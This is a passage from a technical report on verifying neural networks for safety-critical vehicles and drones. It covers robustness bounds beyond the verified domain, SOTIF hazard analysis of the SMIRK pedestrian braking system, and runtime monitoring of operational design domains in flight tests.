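L is harder to compute. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the formula for a ReLU network. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs belongs to one region of the input space, where the network is linear, f(x) = Vx + a. The exact L is the steepest slope of the margin in any region that overlaps the neighbourhood. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Most never occur, but finding which ones do is the same hard problem that verifiers face.

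An alternative that takes little compute is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. This gives a valid L, but often a very loose one, because it ignores cancellation between neurons. For example, the slope of the network max(0, 10x) − max(0, 9x) is never more than 1, but the first layer can stretch a change by 10 and the second can add two changes together, so the product is 20. With a margin of 0.6, the property holds up to 0.6 beyond D, but this method guarantees it only up to 0.03.

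Measuring slopes at random points has the opposite fault. The sample may miss the steepest slope, so the calculated reach may be too long. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) mentions the CLEVER score, a fast estimate of the safe radius, and notes that it is not a certificate.

### Searching for the edge of the safe region

Engineers can avoid using L by looking for the nearest input that violates the property. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an optimisation problem that minimises the distance from a centre c to an input x that violates the property. This minimum distance is the radius of the largest verified ball around c. Every point closer to c satisfies the property, and at least one point on the ball's surface does not.

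They compared this radius with the one from the easily computed L on a three-input network that calculates power flows in a small electricity grid. Each of the three columns uses a different measure of distance.

| Method | Largest change in any input | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by the cheap L | 4.52 | 4.80 | 12.88 |
| Nearest violation | 16.24 | 47.28 | 28.12 |

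The cheap bound therefore missed between half and nine-tenths of the true radius, even with three inputs and fewer than 100 neurons.

Chehade and colleagues then move the centre to make the ball larger. In one dimension, suppose the property holds between 2 and 10 and the search starts at 4. The nearest violation is at 2, so the radius is 2. The nearest violation in the opposite direction is at 10, so the centre moves to the midpoint, 6, and the radius grows to 4. With more inputs, the algorithm averages pairs of violations found in several directions and repeats the process until the radius settles. On the power network, the final balls were three to nine times as large as those from the easily computed L or a fixed centre. But moving the centre away from a recorded input may also enlarge the ball in a direction where no real inputs lie.

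A second algorithm fills an irregular region with many balls. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, most of the balls had radii below 0.07, and on the power network the balls became smaller towards the boundary.

For the image networks, which had three layers and 894 neurons, the researchers used a faster solver that took 1.34 seconds for a digit instead of 10.48. This solver is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only when the set of active ReLUs meets certain conditions. In their tests, the gap from the true optimum was at most 0.004. Even a small error matters, because if the solver returns the second-nearest violation, the "verified" ball contains the nearest one.

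Another approach keeps the centre fixed and runs a verifier at one radius after another. If a ball contains a violation, so does every larger ball with the same centre, so the verdict changes at exactly one radius. For example, if the search covers 0 to 16 grey levels, a proof at 8 and a counterexample at 12 place the change between them, and two more runs locate it to within one level. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search over this range to choose a radius for each of its test images.

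*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) speeds up such searches by reusing earlier results. When the verifier finds that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs can't lead to a violation, it records the combination. The record remains valid for any domain inside the first one, because removing inputs can't create a violation, but it doesn't carry over to a larger domain. Across three kinds of task, including this search for the radius, the method was up to 1.9 times as fast as starting afresh.

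Verification queries take the longest near the point where the network stops being robust. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that running times there tend to become prohibitive. Their method, which restarts the solver from an earlier solution, settled some problems that the same solver couldn't finish from scratch. They tested it on a solver that they do not consider state of the art, so the gain for leading verifiers is unknown.

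Verification often leaves a band of undecided radii instead of a single cutoff. One benchmark that Müller and colleagues describe uses this band to find difficult problems. For each image, its designers look for the largest radius at which a standard attack finds no counterexample and the smallest radius at which simple bounds fail to give a proof. They choose a radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller to the larger. If the simple bounds first fail at 2 grey levels and the attack first succeeds just above 5, they choose a radius of 4.

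A lower proof rate does not necessarily mean that a network is less robust. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports proofs for domains in which a few pixels, anywhere in the image, may take any value. The tool proved 99.8% of the candidate problems with three changeable pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. These figures count successful proofs within a time limit, and a network could be robust in all of the unproved cases. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls robust but unproved cases false negatives.

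The "verdict boundaries" in the title of Ren and colleagues' 2026 paper are depths in the branch-and-bound tree, not edges in the input space. Along each path of the tree, the verifier fixes more ReLUs until its lower bound turns positive, and the boundary is the first subproblem where that happens. Classic methods check every level before it. Because the bound usually rises with each split, Ren and colleagues use its rate of change to estimate where it will cross 0, and skip the levels in between.

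In tests on 500 problems with five networks for digits and small photographs, this search cut the average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, although it was slower on some problems. The search gives no information about inputs outside D, but faster proofs reduce the time needed to verify a larger D.

### Far from the training data

At much greater distances, mathematics gives a more definite answer, and not a reassuring one. Hein and colleagues ask what happens if someone multiplies an input x by a larger and larger factor α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. They measure the network's confidence in class k with the usual softmax formula, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1:

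confidence in k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

Their theorem states that for almost every x, the confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest rise. The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs and the common types of layer, if no region gives two classes exactly the same slopes. The researchers consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

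The proof has four steps:

1. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
2. A ray that leaves a convex region can't come back to it. It therefore crosses a finite number of borders and stays in the last region for good.
3. In that region, the score of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k is the slope along the ray and a_k is a constant.
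4. The class with the largest slope pulls further and further ahead, and softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence close to 1.

If two classes have slopes of 2 and 1 and equal constants, the class with slope 2 leads by α. Its confidence is 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

Past some point on the ray, the highest-scoring class never changes, so a property such as "the label is stop sign" either always holds or always fails beyond that point. The proof does not show that this class is the correct one.

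Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. To test how much this limit helps, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the valid range and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%. They repeated the test on networks they had trained to be unsure about noise, including the worst nearby variations they could find.

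| Training images | Median factor, ordinary network | Still above 95% after cutting back | Median factor, retrained network | Still above 95% after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

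Keeping the pixels in range hardly helped ordinary networks. Retraining mostly worked within the valid range, except on the house numbers. But even the retrained networks became certain about noise when the factor was large enough. The theorem still applies to them because they are ReLU networks.

Radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Each class score is a sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from a training sample. Far from all the samples, every score is close to 0, so with ten classes each gets a confidence of about 10%. Hein and colleagues prove this and give an explicit distance beyond which it holds. They describe finding a similar guarantee for other neural networks as an open problem.

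### Networks that fall back on a constant answer

Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach a constant. They call this constant the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data if the input is ignored. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, it would be a 10% probability for each class.

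The researchers saw this tendency on eight datasets, including blurred faces, sketches of objects and product reviews by unfamiliar customers. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs matching few of the patterns that the network's layers respond to. The signal shrinks from layer to layer, so the network's fixed constants, called biases, determine most of the output.

These results are compatible with the theorem because the two papers change the input in different ways. Hein and colleagues increase the input's size without changing its direction, whereas Kang and colleagues change the kind of input and keep its size limited. Both effects can occur in one network. Kang and colleagues' main theoretical model has no biases, so multiplying its input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. If an unfamiliar image produces two scores 0.1 apart, the confidence is about 52%. Multiplying that image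 by 100 widens the gap to 10 and raises the confidence to 99.995%.

Average confidence can also differ from worst-case confidence. Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on noise, roughly as would happen if its outputs reverted to a constant. But when they searched near the noise images for variations with high confidence, the average rose to 100%. Kang and colleagues also report that the reversion they found doesn't hold for inputs designed to mislead a network.

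Not all accidental changes to an input move a network's output towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, an age-estimation network's output moved towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, it moved away. The network estimated higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Reverting to a constant is safe only if the constant is a safe answer. Suppose that 10% of a pedestrian detector's training frames contain a pedestrian. The best constant answer is then a 10% probability of a pedestrian, so in conditions unlike any in training the detector would tend to report an empty road. Engineers can influence which constant a network reverts to through the training objective. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining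 to answer. With ten classes, always guessing the same class averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to decline. These networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, while standard classifiers, trained without that option, never declined.

Neither result describes how the network behaves just outside D. The theorem concerns inputs far out along a ray. The reversion is a trend across datasets and isn't guaranteed for any single input.

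### Tests beyond the certified region

Only a few experiments have tested certified networks, or networks trained to be easy to certify, on inputs that the certificates don't cover. The most relevant ones are from 2020 to 2024, while the 2025 and 2026 papers above mostly extend what a verifier can prove.

*CTBENCH* (2024) tests certified training, which adjusts a network during training so that a verifier can later prove it robust. Certified training uses bounds on the network's outputs, while adversarial training uses examples chosen to mislead the network. The researchers trained networks on clean digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 or 0.3, and then tested them on digits with corruptions the networks had not seen. Both methods gave better results than standard training on every kind of corruption except brightness changes, where both failed. Certified training did better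 than adversarial training when only the edges of the digits remained, and worse when the images had stripes.

If a verifier has certified a digit for changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, brightening the whole image by 0.2 can't change its label. The brightness failures must therefore come from larger shifts or from digits without a certificate. A certificate for small changes to every pixel didn't extend to larger changes of the same kind, even though a person could read the brighter digit just as easily.

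*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found a similar weakness in randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label and calculates a radius within which that label is very probably stable. Networks certified this way did drastically worse on corruptions that change slowly across the image, such as fog. Networks trained for robustness without certificates remained consistently accurate on the same images, so the images were not too difficult to classify. The finding is particularly relevant to road cameras because they have to work in fog.

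A network can be easier to verify but less robust. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), researchers trained networks against changes of one size and verified them at others. Training with stronger changes raised the share of images they could certify at the smallest size but lowered the share that survived an actual attack of that size. A manufacturer that chose between two networks by the number of proofs could pick the one that fails more often under attack.

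These experiments undermine the assumption that a network with many certificates will also do well on inputs just outside the certified regions. They used small images and artificial corruptions, so they don't show how a verified network in a vehicle would behave.

### What would support a claim of graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually, and in a known way, as conditions get worse. The term can describe an output that varies continuously, the error rate over many inputs, or a set of properties that weaken step by step, but not a single label, which is either right or wrong.

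The margin bound supports such a claim close to D if engineers have m and a proved L. Like Cofer's gradient bound for the space between samples, it also works for continuous outputs. Suppose a taxiing network's offset estimate is within 0.5 m of the truth throughout D and changes by at most 20 m per unit of input distance. For a slightly noisier image of the same scene, 0.05 outside D, the error is then at most 1.5 m. The controller's designers can decide whether that error is acceptable, which they couldn't do from the verdict alone.

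Farther from the verified domain, a chain of proofs with weaker properties is more useful. In the fog formula, the share of light that reaches the camera depends only on the object's distance divided by the visibility. A pedestrian 50 m away with a visibility of 200 m keeps as much contrast as one 35 m away with a visibility of 140 m. Engineers could try to prove detection up to 50 m at the higher visibility and up to 35 m at the lower, and make the vehicle drive more slowly in the thicker fog. These proofs technically enlarge the verified domain, but they are still the strongest evidence of gradual decline, because engineers state at each step what the network can no longer do.

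Where engineers cannot prove robustness, they can estimate how the failure rate grows as the region around an input widens. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes estimating the "adversarial density", the proportion of inputs in a region that violate the property. Its tool gave results with high statistical confidence in cases where ordinary verifiers reached no conclusion. Robustness would decline gradually if the proportion were 0.01% within one radius, 0.1% within twice that radius and 1% within three times that radius, but abruptly if it jumped from 0.01% to 40%.

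However, the proportion depends on how the tester samples the inputs. Random noise on every pixel is a poor substitute for a darker sky or a wet lens. Tests for a road vehicle should vary the conditions that can worsen in service, using real recordings at several levels of each, including levels beyond the ODD. They should also search for the worst cases at each level, because the average failure rate can stay low even if the network fails every time on one kind of scene.

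The percentage of certified images within D is weak evidence of how a network behaves just outside it, and so is the network's own confidence, given what Hein and colleagues found. All the stronger kinds of evidence are limited because someone has to choose in advance how inputs will leave the domain. A margin in pixel space, a series of fog levels and a set of noisy images each cover one kind of departure, and a network that degrades gradually as fog thickens may still fail abruptly when the sun is low.

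## Pedestrian braking and the SOTIF standard: hazards nobody listed

Engineers can test a network in thicker fog or lower sun only after someone has thought of those conditions. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard, also covers hazards that nobody has thought of yet. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies".

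### Hazards without a component failure

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what engineers specified or in what the system can technically do. A car can have such a weakness even if every part works as designed. A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In this example, it is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. The sudden braking harms someone only in some situations, such as when another car is close behind and its driver can't stop in time.

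ISO is revising the standard. The project page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. The scope on that page is the same as in the 2022 edition, which covers emergency braking and driving automation levels 1 to 5.

### Four areas of scenarios and one verified domain

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of a scenario and whether it is hazardous. For a pedestrian braking system, they might contain scenarios like these:

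| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses well ahead of the car, which stops | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car brakes too late |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered umbrellas, but the car brakes for a pedestrian who carries one | Nobody has considered reflective clothing, and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian who wears it |

Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. They test the system in known hazardous scenarios and modify it if the risk is too high. They also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet.

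Whether a hazard is known is a separate question from whether it falls inside the operational design domain (ODD). A pedestrian in reflective clothing on a clear day may be well inside the ODD and still present a hazard nobody listed, while heavy snow may be a well-known hazard outside it.

A proof rules out violations of the property P throughout the verified domain D, even for inputs that nobody has imagined. But an unknown hazardous scenario can remain if its images lie outside D or if P doesn't describe the hazard. A proof can't reveal an inadequate specification, because engineers derive D and P from it.

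A scenario lasts for seconds and includes the car's movement, whereas an input to a camera network is usually a single frame. A scenario can therefore end in a collision even if the network's output is correct for every frame.

### SMIRK's restricted world

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system the researchers developed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the researchers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

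They deliberately chose a minimal ODD:

- single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, with clear lane markings
- a maximum speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h
- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, headlights off and clean sensors

SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, SMIRK checks the latest camera image.
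2. A neural network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. If it does, and simple rules find nothing implausible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It tends to do this well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones, so SMIRK rejects detections with a large reconstruction error. Because this check comes after a detection, it can only prevent braking. It reduces "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, but it can also make the car ignore a real pedestrian, and an object stays rejected once SMIRK has rejected it.

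Borg and colleagues generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scripted scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance. Five basic shapes, including a cone, a cube and a cylinder, served as unfamiliar objects. The training images contained only three of the human figures and the cylinder. The researchers kept the other figures and shapes for two separate test sets.

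A simulated scene contains only what someone has put there, so a fallen branch or a person in a wheelchair won't appear unexpectedly. This makes scripted scenarios a poor source of unknown hazards. The researchers report that clouds were almost the only other variation, so the detector had very few examples of things that are not pedestrians and needed the cylinder images to learn to distinguish people from basic shapes.

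### What the tests found

Engineers who hadn't worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 new images, of which 97% contained a pedestrian. A detection counted as correct if the predicted rectangle and the true one overlapped by at least half of their combined area. The results compare with four of SMIRK's requirements as follows:

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with rejection |
|---|---|---|
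| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Rejection solved this problem by removing 307 false detections within 80 m, but it also removed 2,762 correct ones, about nine for each false one.

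Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results use a limit of 3%. The component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the looser limit.

A larger problem is that SMIRK met the 7% limit on missed images on average but exceeded it for the construction worker, the only adult man in this test set. Rejection raised the number of missed images of him from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the woman rose only from 74 to 87. Nearly all of his missed images were within 50 m, where the test set has about 87,000 pedestrian images. The three figures in the set followed the same scripts, so each should account for roughly 29,000 of these. SMIRK therefore missed the construction worker in about 9% of his images within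 50 m.

This is probably because the construction worker's clothes differ from those of the three training figures. On the earlier test set, which contained two other adults, rejection added only about 20 misses within 50 m. The researchers' log of erroneous behaviour lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and unreliable rejection at close range. It omits the construction worker, although this weakness falls within even this very small ODD and is visible in the researchers' own tables.

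Construction clothing is still only a candidate triggering condition. Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK in 25 complete simulated scenarios with pedestrians. Four of these used the construction worker, and the car stopped in time in all four. The car began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In the worse collision, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards the car while it was travelling at 16 m/s, and it hit them at 15.99 m/s.

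SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and it met this requirement in both collisions. A proof that the detector never misses a pedestrian would therefore not have removed either hazard. Preventing these collisions would take a requirement on something else, such as the car's speed or how early the system has to react.

### The claim that a proof could replace

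SMIRK's safety case rests on tests, reviews and checks of the data, and contains no formal proof. The researchers followed guidance from the University of York that accepts either testing or formal verification as evidence that a trained model meets its requirements. They chose testing because it was much more mature for networks like theirs.

A proof could replace part of the evidence for the claim that the detector performs as required in every situation within the ODD. That claim covers all inputs, but the evidence for it comes from a sample. For daylight, for example, engineers could render the same scene with the sun at its dimmest and brightest permitted levels and define D as all blends of the two images. If P requires a correct detection in every blend, a proof would cover all the light levels in between for that scene.

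Blending images doesn't work for varying a pedestrian's position, because a mixture of one image with the pedestrian on the left and another with them on the right shows two faint pedestrians. To vary the position, engineers would need a network that generates the image, like the one in the taxiing study.

The proof would also have to include the autoencoder, because most of the misses came from rejection. It would leave other parts of the safety case unchanged, including the claim that the images represent the ODD. The researchers explicitly assume that the requirements are correct, and a proof would depend on the same assumption.

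### From counterexample to triggering condition

When a proof fails, the counterexample may point to a hazard that nobody had listed. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" for one that may contribute to hazardous behaviour but hasn't yet been shown to do so. A counterexample is at most that, until engineers have checked four things:

1. The network in the vehicle gives the same wrong output, despite rounding.
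2. The vehicle's sensors could record this input.
3. The input corresponds to a condition in the world that engineers can describe and recreate.
4. The wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

A counterexample that would occur only if an attacker altered the image fails for a different reason, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

The SMIRK tests show why the last check matters. Many of the remaining false detections were of children far from the car, and they counted as false because the predicted rectangles overlapped too little with the true ones. A verifier would return such an image as a counterexample to "correct detection", but the researchers point out that braking for the child would be right.

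Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, apply formal verification to the kind of hazard that SOTIF addresses, though they don't carry out the standard's full process. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. At points along each road, they rendered one clear image and one with fog, darkness or low sun, and used the blends between the two as the domain:

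x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier calculated how far each condition could shift the steering on average along the road. The researchers divided this shift by a limit based on the car's 0.67 m of spare room on each side of its lane, so a value above 1 means the shift exceeds the limit.

For a network trained only in clear conditions, the shift on an urban road was 0.69 in full-strength fog but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. With low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. Anyone who checked only the full-strength images would have concluded that both conditions were within the limit.

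Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate values explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. But the fog and low sun were at full strength on those laps, and at that strength the calculated shift was within the limit. The failures therefore show that the limit missed something, but they don't confirm the danger at intermediate strengths. The researchers leave that for future driving tests.

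The intermediate fog also needs the second and third checks, because a blend is not the same as thinner fog. Suppose full-strength fog has a visibility of 200 m. Under the fog formula from the road section, a blend of 0.41 makes an object 50 m away look as it would in fog with a visibility of about 615 m. But the same blend leaves a dark coat 100 m away about 10 grey levels darker than that thinner fog would. Engineers would need to render the thinner fog itself and run the network on the new image. The fog formula may not be a good substitute for the simulator's rendering either. When the researchers tried it, the network reacted far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, even though the images were fairly similar.

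Two other results fail the second check as they stand. A network trained in all the conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier found combinations of strengths that made the network exceed the limit. These combinations let the strength change freely at each of 133 points along the road, about 14 m apart. Real fog may thicken along a road, but it doesn't jump between arbitrary strengths every 14 m. Engineers could restrict how quickly the strength may change and run the verifier again.

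A verifier can also return too many counterexamples to examine one by one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a neural network that controls a car on a simulated highway. The verifier returned 14,917 regions of counterexamples, each with one representative input. Many may share a cause, so engineers would have to group them before adding anything to a list of triggering conditions. The researchers found many starting conditions that led to crashes in the simulator. They suspect that the simulator's default settings sample only a small part of the permitted starting conditions, which would explain why ordinary simulation could miss these crashes.

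### Estimating the hazards that remain

Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios, but developers can try to estimate how likely a vehicle is to encounter one, which matters more for safety. They must meet a risk level that ISO calls an acceptance criterion, for example no more than one accident in a certain distance. Their evidence for meeting it may be a long drive without hazardous behaviour.

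Suppose that accidents happen independently at a rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is exp(−λ·n). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a fleet has to drive this distance without an accident:

n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Ghalan and colleagues cite a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km for an interstate highway. At that rate, n is about 2 billion km. A hundred test cars that each drove 100,000 km a year would take almost 200 years to cover that distance. The same paper cites a distance of 6.62 billion km to demonstrate an improvement at 5% significance. Over that distance, 10 fatal accidents would be expected at the ordinary rate, and 4 or fewer would be significant evidence of an improvement.

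The calculation assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. After an update to the network, the distance driven before it is strong evidence only if engineers can show that the update didn't make anything worse. Driving mostly in dry weather also provides little evidence about snow, and one severe storm can cause several related accidents. Even if all the assumptions hold, engineers can't learn from an accident-free record which hazards remain.

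Other statistical methods, such as the Good–Turing estimate, use the number of kinds of event seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If engineers sort 10,000 recorded encounters into kinds, and 25 kinds appear only once, that chance is about 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%. The figure depends heavily on how finely they sort. For example, the first construction worker counts as a new kind if they sort pedestrians by clothing, but not if they group all pedestrians together. A new kind of encounter may also be harmless.

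Capture–recapture estimates a total by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds 20 triggering conditions, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Borg and colleagues used this kind of method to estimate the work left after reviewers inspected their documents, but not to estimate unknown scenarios. For hazards, the estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious ones and miss the same obscure ones. For example, two teams using SMIRK's simulator would both miss any type of pedestrian absent from its catalogue, such as girls.

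Developers can also search for triggering conditions systematically. For SMIRK, the researchers divided position, distance, appearance, speeds and direction into classes, which gave 2,430 combinations. Their 25 scenarios cover every pair of classes but only about 1% of the combinations. SMIRK braked in all 25, and again in all 25 when they repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. Even if all 50 runs had been random samples, a failure rate of almost 6% would be compatible with this result.

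The researchers suggest adding search algorithms, which use the results of earlier simulations to choose new ones that are more likely to end in a collision. They can find hazards that a fixed grid misses, but a search that finds no hazards doesn't give the probability that none exist.

A verifier can search a range completely. Testing ten strengths at each of Ghalan and colleagues' 133 points would take 10¹³³ drives, while the verifier covered the whole range in a few minutes. But someone first had to choose fog, darkness and low sun as the conditions to vary. The team left out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element that blends of two images can't represent.

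Some triggering conditions will therefore become known only after people start using the vehicles. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, and ISO cites monitoring SOTIF incidents in the field as an example of a safety measure for that phase.

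## A person detector in flight tests: noticing that the domain has been left

A proof about a neural network has the form "if input x is in domain D, then property P holds". Engineers can use a runtime monitor to check during operation whether the conditions or inputs are still inside the declared domain. When D is a box of measured quantities, the monitor only has to compare each reading with its limits, and it is wrong only if a sensor is wrong. The operational design domain (ODD) of a neural network that processes camera images sets no limits on pixel values, so its monitor has to check something related, such as altitude or image brightness, and can raise false alarms and miss real exits from the domain.

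### A landing site and its limits

In October 2022, researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested such monitors at Cochstedt airport in Germany, on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that detects people at the landing site in images from the drone's downward-facing camera. If it detects anyone, the air taxi must not land. The researchers used mannequins instead of people.

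They defined an operational domain (OD) for the aircraft and a narrower ODD for the network:

| Condition | OD | ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones of the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limits |

The ODD limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, motion can blur the image at higher speeds, and a tilted camera captures people from an unfamiliar angle.

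### Turning the limits into rules

The drone's onboard computer checked altitude, speed and camera angle with RTLola, a language for writing rules about streams of data. An RTLola trigger is a rule that reports a violation whenever its condition is true. The flight controller supplied position, speed and tilt. Satellite positioning measures altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the software subtracted the terrain height given on a map to get the drone's height above the ground. A separate monitor compared the drone's position with the four zones.

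Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate most of these rules automatically:

1. Engineers draw a tree of everything relevant to the operation, such as weather, landing pads and the drone itself. The permitted range of each attribute forms the OD.
2. They select narrower ranges for the ODD.
3. A tool exports the limits as a structured text file. For altitude, the file contains the limits of 20 and 50 m, plus warning limits at 25 and 45 m.
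4. Engineers match each name in the model to a column in the flight log by hand.
5. A program writes an RTLola trigger for each limit.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. The published triggers report a violation when altitude is below 200 m or above 230 m. These limits are heights above sea level, as in the log, and the airfield is evidently at about 180 m. But the log records altitude in millimetres, so without a conversion, a normal reading of 210,000 would exceed 230 and the triggers would always report a violation.

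A wrong column could be harder to notice. One of the two log files in the example contains the attitude setpoint, which in this autopilot is the tilt the software requests, not the drone's actual tilt. A gust could push the camera past 10 degrees while the requested tilt stayed within the limit.

The researchers checked the generated rules on flight-test logs and on simulated Boeing 737 flights in which they deliberately steered the aircraft past its limits. They point out that some conditions, such as cloudiness or an urban environment, have no sensor that measures them directly. If a necessary sensor is missing or fails, nobody can tell whether the aircraft is inside the ODD, so it can't safely use the network. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a follow-on project that simulates rain, snow, fog and changing daylight to test monitoring at the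 edges of an ODD.

### Results inside and outside the ODD

The drone flew the route twelve times. By their planned settings, six flights were inside the ODD and six outside, for example at 80 m, at 10 m, at 15 m/s or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 mannequins, and compared the network's detections with the labels:

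| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the ODD limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The researchers sorted the images after the flights, so the figures measure how useful the ODD limits are, not how an aircraft would have behaved if its autopilot had obeyed the monitor. The improvement also depends on the flight plan, and would have been smaller with fewer flights outside the ODD, even with the same network and monitor. If half of the labelled mannequins were in images from inside the ODD, the network found only about 15% of the mannequins in the other images.

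Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Reducing that figure would take a better network, since checking altitude and speed can't do it. Establishing that the network never misses anyone there would also require a proof. The flight tests included a way to check whether the ODD's conditions held, but no guarantee that the network would detect people when they did.

### A clean reading and a dirty lens

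For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so every operating condition was inside the ODD, but the tape blurred the images.

A second monitor calculated four numbers from each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and edges (the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply). The first three were similar with and without the tape, so a monitor that measured only those would have missed the blur. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 in the normal images used for comparison, so any cut-off between these values would have detected the blur.

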